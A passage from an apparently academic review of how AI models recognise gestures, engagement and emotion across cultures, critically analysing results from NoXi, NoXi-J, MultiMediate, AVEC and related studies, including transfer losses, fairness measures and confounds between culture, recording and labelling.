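Gemma-2B caught nearly every offensive gesture only because it called almost everything offensive. GPT-4o did better, but its average accuracy across offensive and harmless gestures was 64.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Describing the scene, such as a man crossing his fingers at a women's gathering, did not help. DALL-E 3's refusals fell to 4.5%, and the vision-language models rejected harmless gestures even more often.

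Yerukola and colleagues conclude that all the models were biased towards American meanings. The second test supports this for the image generators, which drew the American gesture most of the time. The evidence from the vision-language models is harder to interpret because they only had to answer yes or no to questions such as whether the user could wish someone luck with this gesture in Vietnam. A model that always said no would have made no errors. For gestures that are harmless in the United States but offensive elsewhere, GPT-4o was right 86.7% of the time about the other country and only 30% about the United States. This looks more like a general tendency to judge gestures offensive than a bias towards American meanings.

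In a follow-up, Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries. The pictures in each pair differ in one detail that matters locally. In a Japanese example, a guest gives a plate decorated with either four fish or three, and four is unlucky because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death. Models had to label each picture as culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral, and a pair counted only if both labels were correct. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 25.3% of pairs right and GPT-5.2 got 22.7%, compared with about 11% for random guessing.

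When the researchers replaced the pictures with written descriptions, GPT-5.2's score rose to 45.3%. They concluded that the models have more trouble reasoning about norms than seeing what is in the picture. The descriptions may also have helped by pointing out the detail that matters, such as the fact that there are four fish. The pairs cover gifts and table manners as well as gestures, so the score does not measure knowledge of gestures alone. Companies have since released stronger models.

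### Yes and no

Head movements for yes and no are harder to read across cultures. *Negation Beyond the Verbal Channel* (2026) describes the head shake as one of the best documented non-verbal signs of negation. But Bulgarians traditionally turn the head from side to side for yes and throw it back for no, as the linguist Roman Jakobson described in 1972. Many Greeks and Turks also say no with a single upward toss of the head.

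Software could easily mistake that toss for agreement. The program that counted nods in NoXi+J could register it as a nod, because the head tips back and then returns. Human annotators could make the same mistake if their instructions define a gesture by its meaning. The labelling scheme in *Head, posture, and full-body gestures in unscripted dyadic conversations in noise* (2025) defines a nod as an abrupt vertical movement that signals "reception and agreement". An annotator who applied that definition to a Bulgarian's head toss would record a refusal as agreement.

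Existing tests are unlikely to reveal such errors. The 25 gestures in *Mind the Gesture* do not include a nod or a head shake, probably because the researchers started from lists of offensive gestures. Both studies by Yerukola's team used still pictures, which cannot show which way a head is moving. *Mind the Motions* (2025) tested whether models could explain body language and found that they did much worse than people, but its reference meanings come from a single expert dictionary. The researchers list cultural variation as a limitation.

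Telling the model which country it is in would help only partly. Jakobson recounted that Russian soldiers stationed in Bulgaria in the 1870s tried to adopt the local head movements, and the Bulgarians then could not tell whether a Russian was using the Russian system or the Bulgarian one. Mass media may be mixing the systems further. According to *Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025), some gestures are becoming common across cultures, particularly among younger people.

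These errors matter more for some uses than others. A robot tutor needs to distinguish yes from no when it asks whether a pupil has understood, but a system that estimates engagement may not need to, since a listener who vigorously disagrees is still involved in the conversation.

### Lively hands and crossed arms

The best evidence on how engagement relates to movements without a fixed meaning comes from the NoXi+J conversations. Funk and colleagues compared the energy of each novice's hand movements, roughly how vigorous they were, with annotators' engagement scores. More vigorous movement was correlated with lower engagement among German speakers (r = -0.13) and higher engagement among French speakers (r = 0.12). The English and Japanese sessions showed no noteworthy correlation.

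Both correlations are weak, since hand energy accounts for less than 2% of the variation in engagement in either group. They are also less certain than the reported p-values, all below 0.001, imply. Those values are based on more than half a million video frames per language, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical and there were only 19 German and 21 French sessions. If each session counted as a single observation, the margin of error would be about ±0.5, and neither correlation would differ clearly from zero. The true margin lies somewhere between the frame-based and session-based margins, so the reversal needs checking on new recordings.

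If it is real, the cause may be that "hand energy" combines different kinds of movement. A person who gestures while talking and a person who fidgets while listening can produce the same reading. French novices spent 22.1% of the time making vocal responses, while German novices spent 6.9%, so more of the French hand movement may have been gestures that accompanied speech (illustrators), and more of the German movement may have been fidgeting (adaptors). Funk and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, the two groups differed in how much they talked, but not necessarily in how hand movement relates to interest.

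The researchers also found that Japanese and Chinese participants crossed their arms for noticeably longer than Europeans did while giving backchannels. At other times they behaved much like the Europeans. German novices held their arms open the longest.

Crossed arms are often seen in the West as a sign of reserve, so a model trained on European conversations might lower a person's engagement score for them. In this study, however, listeners crossed their arms while signalling that they were following. The study does not report how crossed arms correlated with engagement in each group, and the Chinese sessions had no engagement scores yet, so the effect of such a mistake is unknown.

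### One model, opposite signs

Suppose a developer trains one simple model on both German and French speakers, and the model predicts engagement by multiplying hand energy by a single number, $\beta$. If both quantities have the same average and spread in each group, and are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the best value is

$$\beta = w_{\text{DE}}\,r_{\text{DE}} + w_{\text{FR}}\,r_{\text{FR}}$$

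where $w$ is each group's share of the training frames and $r$ its correlation. With equal shares, $\beta$ is 0.5 × (-0.13) + 0.5 × 0.12 = -0.005. The model practically ignores the hands, and so loses a useful clue for both groups.

The result is worse for the smaller group when the shares are unequal. If 90% of the frames come from German speakers, $\beta$ is about -0.105, which is close to the right value for them, but the model lowers French speakers' scores when they move their hands. Its mean squared error on French speakers is about 4% higher than if it ignored hand energy. The increase is small because the correlations are weak, but a real model has dozens of inputs, and several might have correlations that reverse between groups. Rescaling the final scores for French speakers would not fix this, because the model has already combined hand energy with the other inputs.

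Funk and colleagues' models offer some support for this account. The researchers used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. Hand energy had a weight of 0.002 in the model trained on all the annotated languages together, compared with 0.006 to 0.011 in the other models. But its weight was still 0.006 in the model trained on German, French and English combined, even though the same reversal occurs among those languages, so cancelling signs cannot be the whole explanation.

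A neural network can avoid the compromise if its other inputs reveal which group a person belongs to. For example, it might learn that lively hands mean restlessness in people who stand with open arms, as the German novices often did, and interest in everyone else. This could improve the average score for both groups, but the network would misjudge a French speaker who happened to stand like a German, and a developer who looked only at group averages would not notice.

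### Emotion from the body alone

Most collections of emotional body movement feature European or American actors. *Asian Emotional Body Movement Database* (Cheng, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) adds motion-capture recordings of 97 professional performers, 54 in Japan and 43 in Taiwan. Each performer wrote three scenarios for each of 12 emotions, such as "eating delicious food" for joy, and acted them at three levels of intensity. The performers wore masks because of the Covid-19 pandemic, so the recordings show no facial expressions. The label on each recording is the emotion the performer meant to show, so annotators' habits can't bias it, but the acting may still be unclear.

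People find the task difficult too. Cheng and colleagues turned clips of six Taiwanese performers into moving dots and showed them to 39 students in Taiwan and Hong Kong, who chose among eight options, including neutral. The students were right 43.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Fear was the easiest emotion to recognize, at 52.2%, while disgust and surprise were below 25%. The order was similar in an earlier study of Japanese performers, in which anger and fear were easiest and contempt and disgust hardest, according to Tohoku University's *How do Asians express emotions through body movement*.

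Recognition rates for individual performances varied far more than that. Rates for anger ranged from 1.3% for one scenario to 97.4% for another, and the scenario about delicious food ranged from 1.3% to 79.5% depending on who acted it. With such variation, six performers are too few to characterise a culture. The students saw no Japanese performers, so the experiment could not show whether they had an own-group advantage.

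This collection became the basis of a challenge at ACII 2026, a conference on computing and emotion. The MMAC workshop presented the results in Puebla, Mexico, on 7 September. According to the organisers' *Challenge description*, teams received 7,992 recordings of 74 performers and had to name the intended emotion in 1,944 recordings of 18 others, half of them Japanese and half Taiwanese. The main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 12 emotions, which counts each emotion equally. The organisers' model reached 25.2% in preliminary tests, compared with about 8.3% for guessing.

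Nishida and Ishiguro (2026) won the award for best performance with *Orthogonal Ensembles and Tested Explanations for Performer-Independent Body-Motion Emotion Recognition*. They averaged the outputs of eleven models that tended to make different mistakes and scored 37.23% on the hidden recordings. The students chose among fewer emotions and saw different clips, so this result does not show that software is worse than people at this task.

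Other entries show which movements the models relied on. *Learning Emotion from Motion* (Suzuki, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the arms from one model's input reduced its macro-F1 from 32.3% to 5.8%, while removing the head lowered it by only about four points. *Efficient and Interpretable Body-Based Emotion Recognition with Lightweight Temporal Convolutional Networks* (Arzate Cruz, Gkikas and Asadi, 2026) found that the upper body was the most informative region on its own. If models rely mostly on the arms, habits such as crossing them could strongly affect recognition. *Learning Emotion from Motion* also found that emotions acted at low intensity were harder to recognise, with a macro-F1 of 30.8% against 38.3% at high intensity. Models might therefore be less accurate for people whose display rules teach them to tone down their feelings, even if their movements had the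 same form.

Both entries that compared the countries did slightly better on Taiwanese performers than on Japanese ones. Nishida and Ishiguro's system scored 38.9% and 35.3%, and Suzuki and colleagues' scored 36.5% and 34.7%. Neither team attributes the gap to culture. Nishida and Ishiguro point out that scores for individual performers varied about fourfold, so a few unusual actors could produce a gap of this size.

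The challenge has "cross-cultural" in its title, but the teams trained on performers from both Taiwan and Japan and tested on new people from the same two countries. The results therefore do not show how much accuracy a model loses on an unfamiliar population. Training on the Taiwanese performers alone and testing on the Japanese ones, and then the reverse, would measure that loss.

A model could also learn to recognise the country itself. Nishida and Ishiguro report that a performer's country could be identified from the motion data about 69.8% of the time, and they describe country as much easier to detect than emotion. That comparison is misleading, because 40 of the 74 performers were Japanese and always guessing "Japan" would be right 54% of the time. The data still contain some trace of where a person was recorded, but it need not be cultural. The recording area was 4.7 by 5.8 metres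 in Japan and 2.5 by 3.7 metres in Taiwan, about a third of the size, and an actor with less room takes fewer steps, whatever their culture.

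## How much accuracy is lost when a model meets a new language group?

To measure how much accuracy a model loses on an unfamiliar population, researchers need recordings of several populations made in the same way and labelled on the same scale. For engagement, the NoXi conversations and their extensions come closest to meeting this need, and researchers have used them to test models across language groups every year since 2024.

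### The recordings

In a NoXi session, the expert and the novice stand in separate rooms, each facing a large screen that shows the other. According to *MULTIMEDIATE '24* (Müller, Dietz and colleagues, 2024), the researchers recruited the experts first, then novices who wanted to hear about one of the topics on offer. The target length was ten minutes, but nobody stopped the conversations, which lasted from 7 to 31 minutes.

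About five minutes in, someone phoned the novice or walked into the room, for example to adjust the microphone. Only the novice knew this might happen, so the recordings include experts reacting to a listener who is suddenly distracted.

The original sessions took place in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, mostly in English, French and German. Funk and colleagues followed the same plan in Japan to record NoXi-J, which has Japanese and Chinese sessions. They gave participants headphones instead of loudspeakers and found many of the Japanese participants through an employment agency. The yearly *MultiMediate* competition uses most of these sessions, divided as follows.

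| Language | Sessions recorded | People | For training and tuning | For testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32 | 26 | 26 | 6 |
| French | 21 | 32 | 11 | 6 |
| German | 19 | 29 | 11 | 4 |
| Japanese | 48 | 48 | 27 | 6 |
| Chinese | 18 | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| Arabic, Italian, Indonesian, Spanish | 12 | 18 | 0 | 12 |

The test set in the last row, "additional languages", has two sessions each in Arabic and Italian and four each in Indonesian and Spanish. *Generalizable Engagement Estimation in Conversation via Domain Prompting and Parallel Attention* (2025), the paper on that year's winning entry, places the NoXi-J recordings in both Japan and China, but Funk and colleagues made all of them in Japan.

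Every session has two participants, and 26 people took part in the 32 English sessions, so each appeared about 2.5 times on average. Japanese and Chinese participants appeared twice on average. If the same person appears in both training and test sessions, a model can do well on its own language group partly because the test includes faces from its training data. That would make the loss of accuracy on a new group look larger than it is.

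MultiMediate also tests models on 20-minute German discussions in which three or four people sit around a table and argue about a controversial topic. Models can learn German from NoXi, but the setting is new, so these discussions help separate the effect of a new language from that of a new setting.

### The cross-test of 2024

Funk and colleagues trained one network on each of four language groups, one on the three European groups together, and one on all four. The Chinese sessions had no engagement labels yet. The team tested every network on the first four sessions of each group and reported the mean squared error (MSE), where lower is better.

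| Trained on | German test | French test | English test | Japanese test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| French | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.021 | 0.027 |
| English | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Japanese | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.017 |
| All three European groups | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| All four groups | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.014 |

The German network's mean squared error (MSE) was more than five times as large on Japanese speakers as on German speakers. The square root of the MSE, which gives a typical error on the engagement scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.09 to 0.21. Two human annotators typically differ by 0.14 to 0.15. The Japanese network also did worse on unfamiliar language groups, with an MSE of 0.017 on Japanese speakers and 0.044 to 0.046 on the European groups.

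Some groups are easier to predict than others, which complicates these comparisons. The English network had a smaller error on German speakers (0.009) than on English speakers (0.020), although it was trained on no German sessions. Comparing two networks on the same test sessions is a fairer way to measure how much accuracy is lost on an unfamiliar group. The German network's error on the Japanese sessions was 2.6 times the Japanese network's, and the Japanese network's error on the German sessions was 5.5 times the German network's. Within Europe, training on another language group added only 0.001 to 0.006 to the error.

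The English and French networks did much better on Japanese speakers than the German network did. Funk and colleagues think the English network benefited from its culturally varied training group, but diversity alone doesn't explain the pattern. The French group was much less varied, and its network did almost as well. The network trained on all three European groups did worse (0.033) than the English or French network.

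There are also only four test sessions, so a change of 0.004 in one session's MSE changes the average by 0.001, which is as large as some of the differences between the European networks. The gap between German and Japanese speakers is harder to attribute to one unusual session. To raise the average from 0.017 to 0.045, that session would need an MSE of about 0.13, or a typical error of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

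The MSE also doesn't show whether a network's errors come from a wrong average level or from a failure to follow changes in engagement during a conversation. If the Japanese labels had a standard deviation of 0.13, a program that always gave their average would have an MSE of 0.017, the same as the Japanese network. If the German network scored Japanese speakers 0.17 too low throughout, that alone could account for its whole disadvantage on the Japanese sessions.

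One of the 49 inputs was the expert's engagement as scored by annotators. A deployed system would not have these scores, so its errors would probably be higher.

### Four new languages in 2024

The same year, MultiMediate added a test on new languages. The competition scores engagement models by the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which does reflect rises and falls in engagement. Competitors trained their models on NoXi, and the models were tested on new NoXi sessions, the new languages and the German group discussions.

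The organisers' simple models, which each used one kind of input, such as body pose or voice, all scored 0.07 to 0.15 lower on the additional languages than on NoXi. The best, which used a network pretrained on speech, fell from 0.64 to 0.51. Models that used only images lost about as much as those that used only sound or words. Müller and colleagues conclude that people in the new language groups also showed engagement differently in their visible behaviour, and attribute this to cultural norms.

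The competitors' systems lost much less. The ten listed entries averaged 0.70 on NoXi and 0.67 on the additional languages. Three scored slightly higher on the additional languages, including the winner (0.73, against 0.72 on NoXi), and a fourth scored the same on both. These results would be unlikely if people in these groups showed engagement very differently from Europeans. However, the test is too small to conclude much about any one language, since it has only two conversations each in Arabic and Italian.

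Scores fell more in a new situation than with a new language. Although the training data included German, the best simple model scored 0.15 on the German group discussions and the winning entry scored 0.59.

### Japanese and Chinese in 2025

In 2025 the organisers added NoXi-J, this time with engagement labels for the Chinese sessions. Withanage Don and colleagues trained one set of simple models on NoXi and another on NoXi-J, using nine kinds of input, and tested each set on both collections. The table gives the CCC for four of these inputs and the average across all nine.

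| Input | Trained on NoXi, tested on NoXi | Trained on NoXi, tested on NoXi-J | Trained on NoXi-J, tested on NoXi-J | Trained on NoXi-J, tested on NoXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice (88 measures such as pitch and loudness) | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Video (VideoMAE v2) | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Single images (CLIP) | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Transcribed words | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
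| Average of all nine | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The nine models trained on NoXi performed very poorly on Japanese and Chinese speakers, and none scored above 0.14. The voice model fell from 0.57 to 0.13 and the video model from 0.66 to 0.07.

The third column shows that NoXi-J is hard even for models trained on it. On average, the NoXi models lost 0.39 when tested on NoXi-J. Models trained on NoXi-J scored 0.20 there, so about 0.27 of the loss seems to come from a harder test and only about 0.12 from training on a different population. Training the video model on NoXi-J recovers only 0.04 of its 0.59 drop.

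This split is rough, because the models trained on NoXi-J may have performed poorly for reasons that better data would fix. They had 41 training sessions, compared with 48 for NoXi, so the amount of data is unlikely to explain much.

The results of simple models also vary from year to year. When the organisers repeated the exercise in 2026 with the same video input and a similar network, the score for training and testing on NoXi-J rose from 0.11 to 0.22. The voice model's score on the German group discussions had risen from 0.15 in 2024 to 0.44 in 2025 with the same input. The size of the gap for any one model is therefore uncertain, but all nine models did better on NoXi-J after training on it.

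The 2025 results also contain what looks like a misprint. The paper's comparison of the competing teams gives the simple voice model 0.44 on NoXi-J and 0.13 on the group discussions. The paper's detailed results and MultiMediate's *Engagement Estimation Leaderboard* have these numbers the other way round. A reader who relied on the team comparison would conclude that a European voice model transfers well to Japanese and Chinese.

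### The best systems since then

From 2025 on, competitors could also train on NoXi-J, and accuracy on it rose sharply. The table gives the highest score by any entry, so scores in the same row can come from different teams.

| Edition | NoXi | Additional languages | NoXi-J | German group discussions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.76 | 0.73 | not included | 0.59 |
| 2025 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
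| 2026 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

By November 2026, the difference in scores between NoXi and the additional languages had almost disappeared. The same team had the best score on both, although no sessions in the additional languages were available for training. At least in this setting, a strong system trained on other populations can apparently perform nearly as well on Spanish or Indonesian speakers as on English speakers.

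NoXi-J remains harder than NoXi, and all 13 entries on the 2026 leaderboard scored 0.10 to 0.23 lower on it. The overall winner, described in *Semantic-Enhanced Sparse Temporal Modeling for Dynamic Engagement Estimation in Multimodal Interactions* (2026), scored 0.80 on NoXi and 0.59 on NoXi-J. The team that did best on NoXi-J scored 0.81 on NoXi and 0.66 on NoXi-J.

In their report on the 2026 edition, Funk and colleagues write that progress seems to be levelling off, citing an improvement of only 0.03 on NoXi. The best score on NoXi-J rose by 0.08 in the same year, so the levelling off applies mainly to the European recordings.

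The systems behind these later results could learn from both Japanese and Chinese speakers, so the results show how much of the gap is left when a developer has some recordings from the new population. They don't measure transfer to those groups. Comparing the organisers' simple model across years can also be misleading. Its score on NoXi-J rose from 0.13 in 2025 to 0.31 in 2026, mostly because the organisers switched to a version trained on NoXi-J.

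The MultiMediate competition also publishes a single CCC for all ten conversations in the NoXi-J test set, six Japanese and four Chinese. A system could reach 0.66 by doing well on one group and badly on the other.

### Does the error favour some groups?

Withanage Don and colleagues used conditional demographic disparity (CDD) to test whether a model rates a group too high or too low. CDD compares average predictions at the same labelled engagement.

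Most of the simple models had a CDD within 0.05 of zero for each language. The larger disparities came mainly from models that used images or video. The video model trained on NoXi scored Japanese speakers too low by about 0.11 and Chinese speakers by about 0.12. If this model predicted 0.70 on average for people whose engagement is labelled 0.70, it would predict about 0.58 for a Chinese speaker with the same label.

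Training on NoXi-J moved the disparities to other groups. One image model scored Italian speakers 0.23 too low and Chinese speakers 0.11 too high, and a video model scored English and Spanish speakers 0.15 too low. Both models gave higher scores to the Chinese speakers, whose data they were trained on.

Among the three best entries of 2025, the largest deviations were for Chinese speakers, followed by Japanese speakers. One might expect the opposite, since the systems were allowed to train on both groups. The 2026 report doesn't include the measure, so it is unclear whether the disparity has shrunk as accuracy has improved.

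Gender disparities were mostly close to zero, with some exceptions. A video model trained and tested on NoXi-J scored men 0.26 higher than women at the same labelled engagement, more than a quarter of the scale. A model using CLIP image features scored men 0.14 lower than women on NoXi. The winning entry of 2025 scored men 0.12 lower than women, while the second and third entries had smaller gaps. The NoXi-J test set has only 20 participant slots, so errors on a few people could produce a large gender gap.

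The voice models had a CDD near zero for every language, and the organisers describe them as accurate and comparatively fair. But a low CDD can also be a sign that a model's scores don't depend on the people it is rating. A program that gave everyone a score of 0.6 would have a CDD of zero for every group and a CCC of zero. On NoXi-J, the voice models trained on NoXi had CCCs of 0.13 and 0.10, so their low disparity there is little evidence that they are fair.

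### Emotion across six cultures

Tests on affect began earlier, in the Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge (AVEC), another yearly competition. It used SEWA recordings in which pairs of friends or relatives discussed an advertisement over their own webcams. Five or six native speakers from each culture rated the arousal and valence of its participants.

Ringeval, Michaud and colleagues (2018), in *AVEC 2018 workshop and challenge*, trained simple models on 34 Germans and tested them on other Germans and on 66 Hungarians. Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues (2019), in *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge*, trained models on both groups and tested them on 70 Chinese participants. The scores are again CCC.

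| Trained on | Input | State | German test | Hungarian test | Chinese test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Face | Arousal | 0.52 | 0.44 | not tested |
| German | Face | Valence | 0.58 | 0.41 | not tested |
| German and Hungarian | Face | Arousal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| German and Hungarian | Face | Valence | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| German and Hungarian | Voice | Arousal | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
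| German and Hungarian | Voice | Valence | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The face models used only the intensity of 17 action units from OpenFace, averaged over a few seconds. They lost 0.09 for arousal and 0.17 for valence between Germans and Hungarians. The second set of models lost 0.21 for arousal and 0.16 for valence between Germans and Chinese people. The models still kept about two-thirds to three-quarters of their accuracy on a culture absent from their training data. For valence, the second set did about as well on the Chinese participants as on the Hungarians, who were in its training data.

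The organisers of the 2019 competition concluded that facial expressions are largely universal and that the voice transfers less well. They point out that in Mandarin the pitch of a syllable changes its meaning, so a model trained to associate pitch with excitement can make errors. This fits the results for arousal, where the voice model lost about two-thirds of its accuracy on Chinese speakers and the face model lost just over a third.

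For valence, the voice model lost 14% of its accuracy between Germans and Chinese people, while the face model lost 25%. But the voice models weren't very accurate to begin with, and they scored higher on Chinese speakers than on Hungarians. The comparison supports the modest conclusion that facial movements were the more useful input in every culture.

The competitions also included a third quality, how much people liked the advertised product. The face and voice models scored close to zero on it in every culture, including among Germans. Comparing these scores across cultures would show almost no loss, because the models couldn't do the task even in the culture they were trained on.

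### Why one study found no loss

The same problem affects the best-known result in the other direction. In *Towards Intercultural Affect Recognition*, Mathur, Adolphs and Matarić (2022) trained a separate model on each of SEWA's six cultures and tested each on all six, giving 30 cross-cultural tests and 6 within a single culture. In 27 of the 30 cross-cultural tests, the model did at least as well as the one trained on the culture being tested.

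The researchers based this count on the root mean squared error, the typical size of an error on the 0 to 1 scale. On Hungarian participants, the Hungarian model had an error of 0.51, while the five foreign models had errors of 0.37 or 0.38. On British participants, the British model had an error of 0.39, while the others had errors of 0.35 or 0.36.

The Hungarian model's error of 0.51 is surprisingly high for such a scale, because always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5.

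CCC ranged from -0.06 to 0.06 across all 36 tests, so none of the models tracked people's emotions to any useful degree, whether or not those people came from the culture the model was trained on. The Serbian model had a CCC of 0.00 on every culture, which is what a constant output would produce, yet its errors were no higher than those of nearly all the other models. Error depended mostly on which culture a model was tested on and hardly at all on which culture it was trained on.

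Mathur and colleagues acknowledge the low CCC and leave it to future work. They correctly found that training within a culture gave these models no advantage, but this doesn't show that emotion recognition transfers well.

Ringeval and colleagues had obtained much better scores on recordings from the same collection, so Mathur and colleagues' lower scores probably come from their method of choosing inputs, not from the data. Mathur and colleagues started with 792 measurements of the face and voice, and used an automatic procedure to keep the one to four that seemed most closely linked to emotion in each culture. For the German model it kept only the horizontal position of one point on the left cheek, which can hardly show whether someone is pleased or excited. The face models in AVEC used all 17 action units, and the organisers trained them to maximise the CCC itself.

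### A new culture or just new people?

A model tested on a new culture is also tested on new individuals, and the change of individuals alone can be enough to make it fail. In *CultureNet*, Rudovic, Utsumi and colleagues (2018) studied this with videos of 30 autistic children from Asia and Europe, each recorded during one session of therapy with a robot. They estimated the children's engagement from face images and tested models within and across the two cultures.

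Models generally did poorly on children they had not been trained on, because the children expressed themselves so differently from one another. A model could therefore fail even on a child from the same culture as those in its training data. When the researchers added a small amount of a child's data to the training set, accuracy on the rest of that child's recording rose significantly.

In *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement*, Rudovic, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied 17 children in Japan and 18 in Serbia, aged 3 to 13. They compared a single network for all the children with a personalised one that had separate parts for each culture, gender and child. The personalised network estimated engagement significantly better for 15 of the children in Japan and 16 of those in Serbia.

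The children's body movements affected the engagement estimate in opposite directions in the two cultures, much as vigorous hand movements did for German and French speakers in NoXi+J. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adapting the network to each culture and how much from adapting it to each child. The training and test data for each child also came from the same session, so the personalised network may have learned patterns specific to that day.

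Autistic children may vary more than the adults in NoXi, but the competition results give reason for similar caution. In 2024, the organisers' CLIP model scored 0.88 on the NoXi sessions set aside for tuning but 0.48 on the NoXi test sessions, although both sets were in the languages it had trained on. On sessions in Arabic, Italian, Indonesian and Spanish, which were new to the model, it scored only 0.10 lower than on the NoXi test sessions.

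Müller and colleagues don't explain the first drop. They may have fitted the model too closely to the tuning sessions, or some of the people in those sessions may also have been in the training set. Either way, anyone who compared the tuning score with the score on the new languages would have found a loss of 0.50 and could easily have attributed all of it to culture.

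## Is the loss due to culture, or to recording and labelling?

The Japanese and Chinese conversations in NoXi-J differ from the European ones in more than the speakers' culture. They also come from another laboratory, and their labels look different. Withanage Don and colleagues treat NoXi-J as a separate domain because of differences in language, culture, recording and labelling, any of which could make a model trained on the European conversations fail on it.

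### Three ways a new group can differ

An engagement model learns a rule that links behaviour to a label, and the rule can fail on a new group in three ways.

People in the new group may behave differently. Suppose German listeners nod up to 8 times a minute and Japanese listeners up to 20, and in both groups people nod more when they are more engaged. A model trained on the German listeners has no examples of 15 nods a minute in its training data, so it may estimate engagement poorly at that rate, even though the rule it learned is right for both groups. Machine learning researchers call this *covariate shift*.

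The Japanese and European labels may have different averages. If the people who score the Japanese recordings add 0.2 to every rating, a model trained on European labels will predict 0.2 too low on every frame, whatever the listener does.

The relation between behaviour and label may also change, which is called *concept shift*. Suppose annotators give German listeners, but not Japanese listeners, lower scores when they fall silent. A model trained on the Germans will score attentive Japanese listeners too low when they are silent. Adding a constant to the scores would not correct this, because the model would then score Japanese listeners too high when they spoke. Concept shift is closest to what people usually mean by a cultural difference, but annotators can also cause it by judging the same behaviour differently in different people.

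### How differently did the groups behave?

Funk and colleagues compared the five language groups of NoXi+J using 94 measurements of posture, movement, face and speech. They ran a statistical test on every pair of groups and added up the differences. The totals were 14.4 to 18.5 between European groups, 16.1 between the Japanese and Chinese groups, and 21.7 to 28.2 between a European and an East Asian group. The inputs therefore differ more between NoXi (the European groups) and NoXi-J (the East Asian groups) than within either collection.

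The similarity between the Japanese and Chinese groups could come from shared habits or a shared laboratory. The two groups did differ widely in at least how much they smiled, with the Japanese participants smiling the most of all five groups and the Chinese the least.

Large differences in behaviour don't always reduce accuracy. French novices spent 75.3% of the time listening and German novices 90.0%, and the French spent about three times as much of the time giving vocal responses. The Japanese novices fell between them on both measures. Yet the German network's mean squared error (MSE) on French speakers was only 0.006 higher than the French network's, while on Japanese speakers it was 0.028 higher than the Japanese network's.

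*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* directly tests how much the inputs matter for recognising emotion. It uses 102 ratings of people's facial reactions to predict the feelings viewers reported for each video. The predictions of a model fitted to Americans had a correlation of 0.70 with Americans' reported feelings but only 0.01 with those of Japanese viewers. A model fitted to Japanese viewers reached 0.80 with Japanese viewers' reported feelings.

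The researchers then standardised each rating within each country by subtracting the country's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The American model's correlation in Japan rose from 0.01 to 0.67, and the Japanese model's correlation in the United States rose from 0.54 to 0.61. Among the North American and European countries, standardising made almost no difference.

Most of the failure therefore came from how strongly the Japanese viewers moved their faces rather than from what the movements meant. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan. But Japanese viewers showed interest, the feeling closest to engagement, more strongly around the eyes and mouth.

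The viewers reported their own feelings, so generous or strict annotators cannot explain the result. But only 61 of the viewers were Japanese, and everyone was told to react expressively, which may have weakened the display rules that apply in ordinary life. The high correlations are also for the average reaction of many people to a video. Engagement software has to score one person at a time, and a single viewer's face predicted the average feeling much less well (0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan).

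### Does the same behaviour go with the same engagement?

To look for a changed relation, Funk and colleagues correlated measurements of each session with the novice's labelled engagement, frame by frame.

| Correlation with the novice's engagement | German | French | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling (AU12) | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Overall body movement | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
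| Fluidity (smoothness of movement) | 0.02 | -0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| The expert's engagement | -0.19 | -0.05 | -0.07 | 0.51 |

Smiling correlated more strongly with engagement in the Japanese sessions than in the European ones, while overall movement correlated much less strongly. A model that learned from European sessions to predict higher engagement when people move more would be relying on a cue that is nearly useless in the Japanese sessions. The correlation between hand movement and engagement had opposite signs in German and French speakers, which suggests that these relationships can also differ within Europe.

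But the correlations for smiling and movement are weak. Even in the Japanese data, smiling accounts for only 7% of the variation in engagement. If each of the 48 Japanese sessions counted as a single observation, the margin of error for that correlation would be nearly 0.3, larger than the difference between it and the European correlations.

The link between the two speakers' engagement is better supported, because a correlation of 0.51 would be clearly above zero even by that strict count. When a Japanese expert was more engaged, the novice usually was too, whereas in the European sessions one speaker's engagement tended to fall slightly as the other's rose. Funk and colleagues suggest that Japanese participants have a stronger need for harmony and adapt more to their partner's mood.

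The recording procedure is another possible explanation. In Japan, the two participants heard the initial instructions together before going to separate rooms, while in Europe the researchers received and instructed each participant separately. Pairs who had just spent time together may have found it easier to respond to each other on screen.

Annotators could also produce such a correlation. If the same generous person scored both speakers in a session, both would get high labels even if their real engagement was unrelated. To reach 0.51 this way, differences in generosity between sessions would have to account for about half the variation in the labels, which is a lot, so the annotators probably explain only part of the correlation.

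The labels also depend on who is talking. German and English-speaking novices scored more than 0.15 higher, on average, while they held the speaking turn than while they were silent. Japanese novices' scores fell only slightly during silence, and were as high during vocal backchannels as during speech. This is the clearest case in the data of a changed relation between behaviour and label, but the difference may come from the annotators rather than the listeners. The annotators came from Germany, France, the United Kingdom and Japan, and Funk and colleagues do not report who rated which sessions.

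### Which inputs did the models use?

A model may not rely on the correlations found in the data, so Funk and colleagues applied SHAP to each of their networks. SHAP takes the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the inputs. An input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input is added to each possible combination of the others.

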